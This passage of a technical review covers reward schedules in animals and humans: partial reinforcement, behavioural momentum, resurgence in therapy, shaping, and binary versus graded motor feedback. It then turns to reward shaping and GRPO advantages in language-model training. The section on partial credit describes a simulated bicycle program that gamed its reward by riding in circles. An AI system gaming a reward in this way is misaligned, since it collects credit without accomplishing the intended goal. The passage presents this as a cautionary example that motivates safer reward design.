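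The gap between trials helps to separate emotion from simpler causes. When trials are only seconds or minutes apart, the taste of the last reward, or a fresh memory of it, can carry over to the next trial, and *Avian Emotions* argues that this can explain persistence without any frustration. But Muzio, Pistone Creydt and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, note that rats rewarded only sometimes also reliably persist longer when trials are far apart. Whatever causes this must last through the long gap, and a learned expectation of frustration could.

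In 1999 Robert Rescorla devised a test whose results are hard to explain with either theory. He mixed always-rewarded and partially rewarded signals in the same sessions, so pigeons often met an always-rewarded signal just after an unrewarded trial. If frustration or the memory of failure had become a cue for food, it should have sustained responding to both signals once the food stopped. But the pigeons kept responding to the partially rewarded signal for longer, and later studies with rats found the same. A supporter of Amsel could reply that the birds learned to tolerate frustration only in the presence of a particular signal, but that would make the theory much less simple.

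Seitz and colleagues offer another explanation, in which an unrewarded peck leaves the habit intact but builds a separate association that inhibits it. Each further unrewarded peck adds less inhibition than the one before. With a learning rate of 10%, for example, the first unrewarded peck raises inhibition from 0 to 0.10, but once inhibition has reached 0.60, the next adds only 0.04. Partial reward builds up inhibition during training, so less is left to learn when the food stops, and pecking declines slowly.

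To test this, the researchers gave the same pigeons another colour that was also rewarded a quarter of the time. With this colour, the white circle disappeared on unrewarded trials, so the birds could be disappointed but could not peck the circle without reward. Pecking declined about as fast as it did for the colour that had always been rewarded, whereas Amsel's and Capaldi's theories predict the usual persistence.

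The experiment is clever, but four birds are too few to establish that two rates of decline are the same. The birds also pecked unusually hard at both of these colours on the first day without grain. Because Seitz and colleagues measured later pecking as a share of first-day pecking, this burst made the decline look steeper. Their model also has a known fault. It predicts that, with enough training, the inhibition will stop a partially rewarded animal from responding at all, which doesn't happen.

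The trial-by-trial evidence fits best with animals learning something from the failures of each particular signal. What exactly they learn is still open.

*The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) reports that partial reward made the trained choice less common during training and more common after the rewards stopped, but that the loss was much larger than the gain. A trainer who withholds some rewards to make a behaviour last may therefore get less of it overall.

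### Behavioural momentum

John Nevin and Randolph Grace compare behaviour to a moving object, with the rate of responding as its velocity and resistance to disruption as its mass. A pigeon that pecks quickly may be easier to disrupt than one that pecks slowly. In their theory, resistance to disruption depends on how much reward the animal has received in the same situation.

In an experiment from 1974, Nevin trained pigeons with two alternating signals, one that brought food 60 times an hour and one that brought it 20 times. Nevin then disrupted the pecking by giving free food in the pauses between the signals. Pecking fell under both signals, but it always fell by a smaller proportion under the richer one. The basic equation is

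$$\log_{10}\frac{B_x}{B_0} = -\frac{x}{r^{a}}$$

where $B_0$ is the rate of responding before the disruption, $B_x$ is the rate during it, $x$ is the strength of the disruption and $r$ is the former rate of reward. The exponent $a$ is about 0.35, so tripling the rate of reward makes behaviour about 1.5 times as resistant. That agrees well with the 1974 birds, whose pecking fell about 1.5 times as steeply under the poorer signal.

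Rewards count toward this mass even if the animal earns them by doing something else. In a 1990 experiment, pigeons could earn food by pecking a key on the right, and the signal told them which of these conditions applied:

| Signal | Food per hour for the right key | Food per hour for the left key |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 45 |
| B | 15 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 0 |

The birds pecked the right key least under signal A, because pecking the left key earned more food. But when the experimenters fed them beforehand or stopped the food, pecking on the right key was much more persistent under A than under B, and about as persistent as under C. Adding food for a competing behaviour made the original one rarer but more persistent. Other researchers found similar results when they gave extra free rewards to rats, to students typing with a puzzle book nearby, and to adults with intellectual disabilities sorting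 objects with a television on.

The partial-reward effect looks like a flat contradiction of this theory, because no schedule is richer than continuous reward. Nevin and Grace reply that extinction does two things to an animal. It breaks the link between the response and the food, and it changes the situation by removing the food. The second disturbance is larger after a rich schedule. Their equation for extinction therefore has an extra term:

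$$\log_{10}\frac{B_x}{B_0} = -\frac{x\,(c + d\,r)}{r^{a}}$$

Here $x$ is the time since the food stopped, $c$ is the effect of breaking the link, and $d\,r$ is the effect of the changed situation, which grows with the old rate of reward. Nevin and Grace set $c$ at 1 and estimated $a$ as 0.35 and $d$ as 0.001. With those values, an animal that used to get 500 rewards an hour would still respond at 68% of its old rate after one session without food. At 4,000 rewards an hour, which continuous schedules in their laboratory sometimes exceeded, it would respond at only 53%. One equation therefore fits both facts. Persistence rises with the old rate of reward up to about 500 an hour, then falls because the effect of the changed situation outweighs the benefit of more frequent reward.

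This solution is neat, but the evidence for it is thin. Nevin and Grace fitted four adjustable numbers to nine averages from an experiment with only two overall rates of food, and they acknowledge that this is not a good test. The equation also can't produce the burst of extra responding that often follows the loss of reward. It implies that at 20 rewards an hour the animal would respond at 44% of its old rate, so a very lean schedule should produce less persistence than continuous reward, which is hard to reconcile with the partial-reward effect.

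Williams and Bell (2000), in *The uncertain domain of resistance to change*, challenge the theory's foundations. They argue that in several experiments, persistence changed with the link between response and reward even though the situation offered the same amount of reward. They also dispute Nevin and Grace's claim that an animal's preference between two situations measures the same "mass" as its persistence, because some experiments found that preference and persistence did not vary together.

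### When an old behaviour returns

Therapists often reduce a harmful behaviour by rewarding a better one in its place. According to momentum theory, those rewards also make the harmful behaviour more persistent. Nevin and Grace describe a child who stole food. Rewards for proper eating made stealing much rarer, but when staff physically blocked the thefts, the child kept trying for far longer than before the rewards began.

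A related problem is resurgence, the return of an old behaviour when the one that replaced it is no longer rewarded. The laboratory procedure has three phases. First, the animal gets food for one response, such as pressing the left lever. Then only the right lever produces food. Finally, neither lever does. The animal often goes back to the left lever, which it had nearly stopped pressing, because extinction had suppressed the old response without erasing it.

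*Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives a version of the momentum equation that covers this case:

$$\frac{B_t}{B_0} = 10^{-t\,(c + d\,r + p\,R_a)/(r + R_a)^{0.5}}$$

The new quantity $R_a$ is the rate of reward for the replacement behaviour, and $p$ is how strongly that reward suppresses the old one. $R_a$ appears in the numerator because rewarding the replacement suppresses the old behaviour, and in the denominator because it also adds mass. When the replacement is no longer rewarded, the suppression ends at once but the added mass remains, so the old behaviour returns. The equation suggests three ways to limit this: rewarding the old behaviour less often before treatment, rewarding the replacement less often during treatment, and making treatment longer, since $t$ is the time since the old behaviour was last rewarded.

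*Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory* (Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) combined tests of all three with 24 children who injured themselves or attacked others. Therapists first rewarded the destructive behaviour with something the child wanted, such as about 20 seconds with a favourite item. Next they taught the child to ask for it and stopped rewarding the destructive behaviour. In the last phase, they rewarded neither the asking nor the destructive behaviour. Each child went through a test condition and a comparison condition, in rooms of different colours so that the child could tell them apart. The analysis excluded three children who showed little or no resurgence in either room.

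| What therapists changed | Less resurgence, as a share of the earlier rate | Less resurgence, in acts per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer reward for destructive behaviour before treatment | 6 of 6 children | 3 of 6 |
| Rarer reward for asking during treatment | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Three times as many treatment sessions | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All of these together | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The typical reduction in destructive behaviour from rarer reward before treatment is 67% when later outbursts are measured as a share of the starting rate, as in the first column of results, but only 10% when they are measured in acts per minute. The measures differ because children could behave destructively more often when that behaviour was rewarded less often, and a higher starting rate makes the same number of later outbursts a smaller share. A boy called Owen did better in the test room as a share of his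 starting rate, yet averaged 11 destructive acts a minute there and 9.8 in the comparison room. For a parent, the acts per minute matter more.

Momentum theory also predicts that rewarding asking less often will reduce resurgence, but resurgence rose in two of three children. Three children are too few to refute the theory, though Mitteer and colleagues note that other studies of this variable are also mixed, and they advise clinicians to look at alternatives. The main rival is resurgence as choice. Kranak, Falligant and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Prospective Application of Behavioral Momentum Theory and Resurgence as Choice* that, under this theory, an animal or person divides its behaviour among the options according to their current relative value. When asking stops working, its value falls, and the old behaviour becomes more attractive by comparison. This account doesn't rely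 on stored mass, and it implies that big sudden cuts in reward are riskier than small ones, as one of the studies that Kranak and colleagues reviewed found.

Resurgence is common outside the laboratory. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* cites a study that found it in as many as 76% of cases in which therapists gradually made rewards rarer. A break from treatment may make resurgence worse, because extinguished behaviour tends to recover on its own over time. *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* suggests that this recovery could add to the resurgence.

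### Where the partial-reward effect fails or reverses

Recent fear-conditioning experiments in mice found no extra persistence after partial reinforcement. In *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, Cazares taught mice that a tone came before an electric shock and measured how long they froze when they heard it. For some mice every tone ended in a shock, and for others half did. The mice then heard 12 tones a day without shocks for three days, and freezing declined equally in both groups. The result was the same with 10- and 25-second tones, and with more or less training. In a test with a weaker shock, Cazares added a group that was shocked after only 10% of tones, and their freezing did not last longer either.

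These results are fairly convincing for this procedure, but they may not hold for fear in general. People consistently show the partial-reward effect in fear experiments, and so did mice in an earlier study with one trial a day. Cazares suggests that closely packed trials may have hidden the effect here. Alternatively, freezing may be too important to a mouse's survival to depend on the finer details of a schedule.

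The effect can also reverse when one subject experiences both schedules. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) compares two similar experiments with opposite results. Kruse and Overmier taught rats to press one lever after a clicking sound and another after a tone. Ten correct presses in a row always brought food after one sound, but only half the time after the other. When the food stopped, the rats showed the usual effect and kept up the half-rewarded behaviour for longer. Frode Svartdal gave people a task with two coloured lights, one of which brought feedback more reliably, and the more reliably rewarded behaviour lasted longer.

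Lowe and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the two signals require different responses or the same one. In their account, expecting no reward becomes a cue during training for the response to the partially rewarded signal. When rewards stop, both signals produce that expectation. In the rats, it prompted presses on the partially rewarded lever even after the other sound, when that lever was wrong, so accuracy after that sound collapsed. In Svartdal's task, both lights required the same response, so the expectation prompted the right behaviour in either case. A computer simulation based on this idea reproduced both results. But the pigeons in Seitz's experiment showed the ordinary effect even though they pecked the same circle for every colour, so the number of responses can't be the whole explanation.

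### Rats and toads

Toads differ more from rats. A dehydrated toad will travel along a runway to sit in a shallow pool, because it absorbs water through a patch of skin on its belly. Muzio and Papini's group gave toads one trial a day, which rules out carry-over from the last reward. Toads that found water on every trial learned faster than those that found it only on some, and they also took longer to quit.

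Toads differ from rats in two other ways. Rats often quit sooner after large rewards, but toads rewarded with up to 1,280 seconds in the pool persisted longer than toads rewarded with 20 seconds. When the reward fell from 1,280 seconds to 80, the toads adjusted without the overshoot that rats often show.

Muzio and colleagues then tried rewarding toads with a slightly salty solution, which left their weight about the same, instead of pure water. When they switched toads from one liquid to the other after 12 trials, the toads changed speed gradually, whichever liquid they had started with. In another experiment, toads that had received an unpredictable mixture of water and salty solution quit about as fast as toads that had always had water. Unpredictable rewards therefore didn't make these toads persist longer, as happens with rats, but didn't make them quit sooner either.

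Papini and colleagues conclude that toads learn habits without expecting a reward. Each reward strengthens the habit, and more or bigger rewards strengthen it further. The toad doesn't anticipate water, so a smaller reward can't disappoint it and unrewarded trials can't teach it to tolerate disappointment. This is the simple rule with $V$ that failed for rats, in which the always-rewarded animal lasts 16 trials and the half-rewarded one 9. On this view, rats differ from toads because they also learn what reward to expect.

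The toads ran faster for more water, so they did notice the size of the reward, which makes the lack of contrast more informative. But a missing effect is weak evidence that an animal has no expectations. The mice in Sanderson's experiments clearly knew how often each signal was rewarded, and they showed no partial-reward effect either. The case for habit learning in toads is stronger because several effects reverse together. A more direct test would be to make the water unpleasant somewhere other than the runway. A toad that expects water at the end should then slow down on its next run, while a toad with only a habit should set off as usual.

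## How do trainers get gradual improvement from yes-or-no feedback?

Crespi's rats could already run and Nevin's pigeons could already peck, but trainers usually want something the animal can't do yet, such as a dog staying put for a full minute. If the trainer rewards only full-minute stays, a dog that always gets up after five seconds never earns a treat and has nothing to learn from. Trainers usually solve this with shaping. Each stay still either earns a treat or doesn't, but the trainer rewards stays of a few seconds at first and requires longer ones as the dog improves.

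### A standard that follows the learner

Most trainers use their own judgment to decide when to raise the standard. A percentile schedule uses a rule instead, comparing each response with the learner's own recent ones. Galbicka, in *Shaping in the 21st century* (1994), recommends these schedules for applied work because they make training consistent across trainers but still adjust to each individual.

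Suppose a dog's last nine stays lasted 4, 7, 3, 10, 6, 2, 9, 5 and 8 seconds, and the trainer wants to reward about 30% of stays. If the dog isn't changing, its next stay is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten. To reward the top three places, the trainer requires the next stay to beat the seventh-shortest of the nine, which is 8 seconds. In general, with $m$ recent responses and a target reward rate $w$, the response to beat is number $k$ from the bottom:

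$$k = (m+1)(1-w)$$

Here that is 10 × 0.7 = 7. Now the dog stays for 11 seconds and gets a treat. The trainer drops the oldest stay from the list, adds the new one and finds the seventh-shortest again, which is now 9 seconds. A stay of 8.5 seconds would have earned a treat before this update but not after it.

A treat means only that the stay was one of the three longest of the last ten, whether it lasted 11 seconds or 20. But because the standard moves, the trainer keeps rewarding stays that are long for this dog at the moment, and the dog's typical stay lengthens. If the dog gets tired and its stays shorten, the standard drops too, so the dog keeps earning treats. The trainer still has to time every stay, so the method needs a graded measurement even though the reward is binary.

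If the list is short, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the standard a lot. *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules* (2007) reports that the method worked best with a relatively long list of 20 observations.

The target success rate also matters. Van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues, in *Enforcing a high success percentage interferes with reward-based motor learning* (2026), tested two target rates on 267 visitors to a science museum. The visitors drew circles without seeing their hand, and a cartoon bear looked happy or sad after each one. Nobody told them that the goal was to double the size of their first circles. For one group, a circle counted as a success if its error was smaller than the median of the last ten errors. The other group had a more lenient standard, meant to produce an 80% success rate. After 80 circles, the first group had covered 52%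 of the distance to the goal and the second 40%.

The lenient standard was often too lenient to show people how to change their drawing. The goal was to draw bigger circles, but a circle slightly smaller than the person's first ones could typically still earn a happy face. The extra successes didn't increase motivation either, which both groups rated at 3.8 out of 5. The comparison is imperfect because van der Kooij and colleagues had tested most of the first group in an earlier study.

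Trainers can also choose how quickly to tighten the standard. *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping* compared three ways of narrowing the rewarded area around a target in a computer task where people learned where to click. Narrowing it quickly at first and slowly later worked best, a steady pace came second, and a slow start was worst. People could eventually hit the target on every click in that task, which isn't true of most skills.

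### Clicks and jackpots

A treat may take several seconds to reach a dog, and by then the dog may have done something else. Many trainers therefore use a marker, such as the click of a small plastic box, as soon as the dog does the right thing. The dog has learned that a click means food is coming, so the click can work as a reward before the food arrives.

Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, uses a standard learning model in which an act receives less credit the longer it takes for the first reliable sign of reward to arrive. If credit halves each second, a treat that arrives after three seconds strengthens the act only an eighth as much as an immediate one. A prompt click removes most of that loss. Cesarano also describes an experiment in which people learned a movement skill with rewards delayed by either one second or six. With the longer delay, people learned quickly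 at first but soon levelled off, performed worse at the end and improved less overnight.

A click adds information about timing but is still a binary signal. Some trainers fade out the food once the click is established, but this practice has less evidence behind it. In the review *What's in a Click?*, 85% of the studies gave food after every click.

A jackpot, by contrast, is a graded reward. The trainer gives the dog a handful of treats for doing something rare and excellent. Under the simple learning rule from the previous section, a reward of 1 raises a response's strength from 0.5 to 0.55, while a reward of 5 raises it to 0.95. Ordinary treats would take about 22 trials to reach 0.95, because each one adds less than the one before. However, the rule doesn't account for contrast between rewards. A dog that has just had five treats may find the next single one disappointing.

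Controlled evidence for jackpots is scarce, and trainers rely mostly on their own experience. The runway experiments don't settle the matter, since their rats almost never earned more food by running better. A proper test would give two groups of animals the same number of jackpots, one group for its best responses and the other at random. If both groups improved equally, any benefit would come from the surprise or the extra food, not from learning which responses were best.

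### What people learn from a hit, a score or a visible error

Researchers have compared different kinds of feedback more carefully in people, mostly with reaching movements. In the usual task, a screen hides the person's arm, and a cursor represents the hand. The experimenter rotates the cursor's path so that the person has to aim to one side to hit the target. Someone who can see the cursor learns how far the reach missed and in which direction. A graded score shows only the size of the miss, and binary feedback shows only whether the reach hit the target.

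*Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* (Izawa and Shadmehr, 2011) compared two groups of seven people. Both groups saw the target explode when they hit it, but only one could see the cursor. The rotation between hand and cursor grew by one degree every 40 reaches until it reached eight degrees. By the end, the two groups had shifted their aim by nearly the same amount, 7.63 degrees with the cursor visible and 7.49 with only hit-or-miss feedback.

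The two groups had learned different things, though. When asked to point to where their hidden hand had been, people in the cursor group were now off by about nine degrees, while people in the hit-or-miss group judged their hand position as before. In a second experiment, the hit-or-miss group also applied less of the new aim to targets in nearby directions. Binary feedback seems to have taught people which movement worked for the target they practiced on, whereas seeing the cursor changed their sense of where their hand was.

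The slow rotation probably helped the hit-or-miss group a lot. Each step was so small that many reaches still hit, and the group succeeded on 76% of its reaches. A sudden large rotation could have made every reach miss.

Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2015), in *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance*, offer a simple model of how hits can move a person's aim little by little. Each reach combines the current aim, a deliberate variation and an accidental wobble. The person adds the deliberate variation to their aim after a hit and keeps the old aim after a miss. For example, someone aiming at 5 degrees might try 2 degrees further and wobble 1 degree more, reaching to 8 degrees. If the reach hits, the new aim is 7 degrees, because the person can't repeat a wobble they didn't know about. With a larger wobble, more hits are due to luck, so the person learns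 less from each one.

With a graded score, people can learn a sudden change. Nikooyan and Ahmed (2014), in *Reward feedback accelerates motor learning*, introduced a rotation of 30 degrees all at once and gave a score from 0 to 1,000:

$$R = 1000 \times \left(\frac{180 - |\theta|}{180}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\theta$ is the error in degrees, and $\alpha$ is 1 for a gentle scale and 3 for a steep one. A reach that is 30 degrees off to either side scores 833 on the gentle scale and 579 on the steep one. People with only this score ended up about as accurate as people who saw the cursor, but they took longer. The steep scale produced faster learning at first, fell behind the gentle one for a while in the middle, and led again at the end. Adding a score roughly doubled the speed of early learning for people who could see the cursor.

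In Nikooyan and Ahmed's study, people who learned from the score alone also applied the new aim to other directions, unlike Izawa and Shadmehr's hit-or-miss group. This might be a benefit of grading, but Nikooyan and Ahmed had no binary group, and their rotation was larger and sudden, so the cause could be something else.

Galea, Mallia and colleagues (2015) tested both graded and binary feedback in *The dissociable effects of punishment and reward on motor learning*. They found that negative feedback of either kind sped up learning, provided it depended on the person's last movement, while positive feedback did not. People in this task were also adapting to errors, so the score was not their only guide. Grading may matter more when people have only the score to learn from.

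A binary reward can also carry graded information if its probability varies with the action. In *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, Lao and colleagues (2019) made the chance of a success signal rise as people's aim moved in one direction. People learned faster when that chance rose steeply. A single success doesn't show how good an aim was, but a person who tries several aims can notice which ones succeed more often.

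### Does the learning last?

Several experiments suggest that people retain a movement better after binary feedback than after seeing their errors. Therrien and colleagues trained 60 young adults to counter a 15-degree rotation. One group saw the cursor. A second got only hit-or-miss feedback while the rotation grew on a fixed timetable. A third also got hit-or-miss feedback, but a reach counted as a hit if it went further in the right direction than the average of the person's last ten, up to a limit. This rule, which is close to a percentile schedule, produced the fastest early learning. All three groups learned the new aim, but over 100 more reaches without feedback, the cursor group drifted back toward its old aim, while the hit-or-miss groups mostly kept the new one.

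The difference was much larger in people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps correct movements. With the cursor visible, these patients seemed to adapt almost fully, but they returned nearly to their starting point as soon as it disappeared. They had been using the cursor to correct each reach as they made it, and had not learned a new aim. With the moving standard, they adapted less but kept the change. Detailed feedback can therefore help learners perform well while it is available, even if they have learned little.

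In *Overcoming motor "forgetting" through reinforcement of learned actions* (Shmuelof, Huang and colleagues, 2012), people first adapted to a 30-degree rotation with the cursor visible, and binary feedback came afterwards. *The interplay between cerebellum and basal ganglia in motor adaptation* reports that they then practised for another 80 trials, some with the cursor and some without it. After a short spell with a 45-degree rotation, a false display showed every reach as perfect. People who had practised with only hit-or-miss feedback went back to the 30-degree aim, as if it had become their normal one. Of the people who got both kinds of feedback, some kept the new aim and others quickly lost it.

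*Error-based and reinforcement learning in basketball free throw shooting* also found this advantage. Seven days after training, the group that learned from reinforcement was still improving, while the group that learned from its errors had fallen back to its starting accuracy.

Other results are less favourable. *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors based on reward* used binary feedback to correct people's natural errors in judging where their hand is, but the correction faded as much as it did after cursor feedback. In *Motor learning mechanisms are not modified by feedback manipulations*, Nardi, Faisal and Haar (2025) had 32 people play billiards in virtual reality, where they could feel their own real movements, and concluded that changing the feedback did not change how the players learned.

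In *Implicit reward-based motor learning*, people learned from binary feedback to aim either 7.5 or 25 degrees away from a target. When the experimenters removed the feedback and told them to reach straight for the target, only two or three degrees of the change remained in either group. Most of the learning was apparently a deliberate strategy that people could drop on request. The review *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* also concludes that only a small part of what people learn from binary feedback is automatic. A retention test may therefore measure whether people think they should keep using the strategy, and the result can depend on the test's instructions.

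Reward itself could also explain some of the benefit. *Reward improves long-term retention of a motor memory* compared rewarded, punished and neutral training. All three groups improved equally during practice, but six hours later only the rewarded group had kept its gains. Binary feedback may help memory because people find it rewarding to hear that they succeeded, in which case an equally rewarding graded score might work just as well.

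### Giving feedback less often

A related claim is that people remember more if they get feedback on only some attempts. In a 1990 experiment, Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt had people practise a patterned lever movement. One group saw its errors after every attempt, and the other saw them after half of the attempts, with more feedback early on. The groups did about equally well during practice, but the second did better a day later without feedback. The usual explanation is that people come to depend on constant feedback, much as the cerebellar patients depended on the cursor.

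This became standard advice for coaches and therapists, but the evidence for it has weakened. Brad McKay and colleagues pooled the later experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis and found the benefit too uncertain to rely on, partly because most of the experiments were small. The claim also concerns how often learners receive information about their errors, whereas the partial-reinforcement experiments studied how often a correct response earns a reward.

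### Partial credit and the bicycle that rode in circles

Trainers can also give partial credit instead of moving the standard. The final goal stays fixed, and the learner earns some reward for getting closer to it, but the learner may find a way to collect the partial credit without ever reaching the goal.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. They rewarded it for moving toward the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles near the start, because it collected a reward each time it approached the goal and could then move away without penalty.

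In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ of the task, such as a position of the bicycle, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its potential. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns a bonus, on top of the ordinary reward, of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Take $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity, and let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in metres. Riding from 100 metres away to 90 earns a bonus of 10, and riding back costs 10. A full circle earns nothing.

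The same cancellation happens on any route. With discounting, the bonuses from the first three moves add up to

$$(\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2) = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, the total is always $-\Phi_0$, which depends only on where the attempt started. The bonuses add the same amount to every way of behaving from that start, so the best behaviour without them is still the best with them. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form makes the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one task.

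The condition about endings applies to failures as well as successes. Suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal and falls when it is still 60 metres away. It has earned 40 in bonuses, and the fall moves its potential from −60 to 0, which earns another 60. Its bonuses total 100, the same as if it had reached the goal, so only the ordinary reward for arriving separates the two attempts. Partial credit for a finished but failed attempt, such as 0.84 for a program that passes 21 of 25 tests, doesn't cancel in this way, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

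The theorem also applies only to the best possible behaviour. A badly chosen potential can steer a learner toward worse behaviour for a long time, and the learner may still be behaving that way if training stops before it finds the best behaviour.

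## What does each signal tell the learning algorithm?

In the running example, each advantage was the reward minus the group's mean. GRPO also divides this difference by the group's spread, measured as the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean).

### Passes and fails

Let $p$ be the share of a group's attempts that pass. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, so the average score is also $p$. Each pass lies $1-p$ above the average, and each fail lies $p$ below it. The average squared distance is therefore

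$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Dividing each distance by $\sigma$ gives the advantages:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Two of the eight programs in the running example pass all their tests, so $p$ is 0.25. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the six failures gets −0.58. The positive advantages add up to +3.46 and the negative ones to −3.46. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that the two totals are equal in size in every mixed group.

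| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail | Spread $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |

A rare pass gets a strong push, as Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, points out, while the common failures around it get a weak one each. Once the model usually passes, the rare failure gets the strongest push. (Some software uses a slightly larger estimate of the spread, which *SPPO* (2026) derives. It would reduce the +1.73 to +1.62.)

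Raising the reward for a pass from 1 to 10 would change none of these numbers. The distances from the average would be ten times as large, but so would the spread they are divided by. Crespi could make rats run faster by giving them larger rewards, but a developer can't make GRPO's steps larger that way. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so a reward of 10 would make each step ten times as large.

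The binary reward also pushes all failures down equally, however much they got right. *Learning from Failures* (2026) treats this as a defect. Program C passed 21 of its 25 tests and program G passed none, yet both get −0.58. If the reward were the share of tests passed, C would get +0.86 and G would get −1.26.

### Groups that teach nothing

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all pass or all fail. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, this happens in a group of $G$ attempts with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that probability is under 1% when the model passes half the time, but 66% when it passes one time in twenty.

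Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. The model solved about 11% of the problems either every time or never, and a bigger group wouldn't help with those. These figures describe one model at one moment, and the share changes as a model learns. It can be higher in actual training. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of 800 groups of four were unanimous in one run.

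One remedy, used by DAPO, is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until there are enough mixed ones. Another is to compare each attempt with a fixed reference instead of the group's average, so that when every attempt in a group fails, all of them become less likely. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* tested the fixed reference on school-level word problems. With groups of four, it led to 73.8% correct answers, against 28.4% for a method that subtracts the group average. With groups of eight, the results were 85.8% and 81.7%, so the fixed reference helped mostly when groups were very small.

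A developer could also add fake failures to an all-pass group. Each added fake increases the advantage of every real pass, with no upper limit. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives this and warns that the larger advantage doesn't improve performance, which makes sense, since the fakes add no information about the problem.

The biggest attraction of a graded reward is probably that it avoids many groups where GRPO learns nothing because every attempt gets the same reward. Eight failed programs will often pass different numbers of tests, so GRPO can still compare them.

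Among groups that contain both passes and fails, an even split gives the strongest signal. Bay and Yearick prove that for binary rewards the update equals the spread $\sigma$, which is largest at an even split, times a contrast between the passes and the fails. The contrast is the average direction that makes the passes more likely minus the average direction that makes the fails more likely. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) therefore steers training toward a 50% pass rate, though it cautions that the actual step also depends on how much the text of the passes differs from that of the fails.

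Dividing by the spread gives more weight to groups in which most attempts pass or most fail. For the same contrast, a group with one pass in eight gives an update 66% as strong as an evenly split group with the division, and 44% as strong without it. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of problems reached a 99% pass rate with the division and 88% without it. In a language model, learning one problem can help or harm performance on another. The simulation left out this effect because each problem had its own single adjustable number.

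### When a trivial gap becomes a full-size lesson

GRPO can train as hard on a tiny difference in scores as on the difference between right and wrong. If a judge scores four answers to a question at 0.50 and four at 0.51, the mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005. GRPO divides each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers had failed and four had passed.

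Binary rewards of 0 and 1 limit this effect. In a mixed group of eight, their spread is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it multiplies each reward's distance from the average by about 2 to 3, compared with 200 in the alternating group.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an even more lopsided case. Using the larger estimate of the spread, an answer that scores slightly higher than seven equal ones gets +2.47 and the others get −0.35, however small the difference. In the paper, models learn to make recommendations, with rewards estimated from the responses of a limited number of people. When the gaps between scores are as small as the estimation error, the answers that training favours depend on who happened to respond. Dividing by the spread of the whole training batch instead would keep these gaps small.

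The analysis in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) implies that with only two attempts per prompt, the higher-scoring attempt always gets +1 and the lower-scoring one gets −1. A graded reward then has the same effect as a binary verdict on which attempt is better.

Whether the division does harm depends on how much of the gap between scores is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as true quality plus random noise. If the answers are about equally good, most of the gap is noise, and dividing magnifies it. Leaving out the division improved results with dense, noisy rewards but made little difference for mathematics problems with binary rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) supports this by proving that, other things being equal, updates get noisier as the variance of the rewards shrinks.

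### Rewarding the least bad answer

A graded failure gets a positive advantage if it beats the group's average, as programs C and D did.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge two solutions to a problem, rating each from −2 for surely wrong to 2 for surely right. The reward was positive if the ratings favoured the correct solution, and otherwise −1 or −2, depending on the size of the mistake. In one attempt, the model rated the correct solution −1 and the incorrect one 1, which earned a reward of −1. The average reward in its group was −1.125, as it would be with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2. The attempt's advantage was therefore +0.125 before any division, and training made its wrong verdict more likely because another attempt was worse.

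In an early batch that Garg and colleagues examined, 18% of attempts were failures with a positive advantage. Under a binary reward, that share is always zero, because a failed attempt gets the lowest possible score, which can't be above the average.

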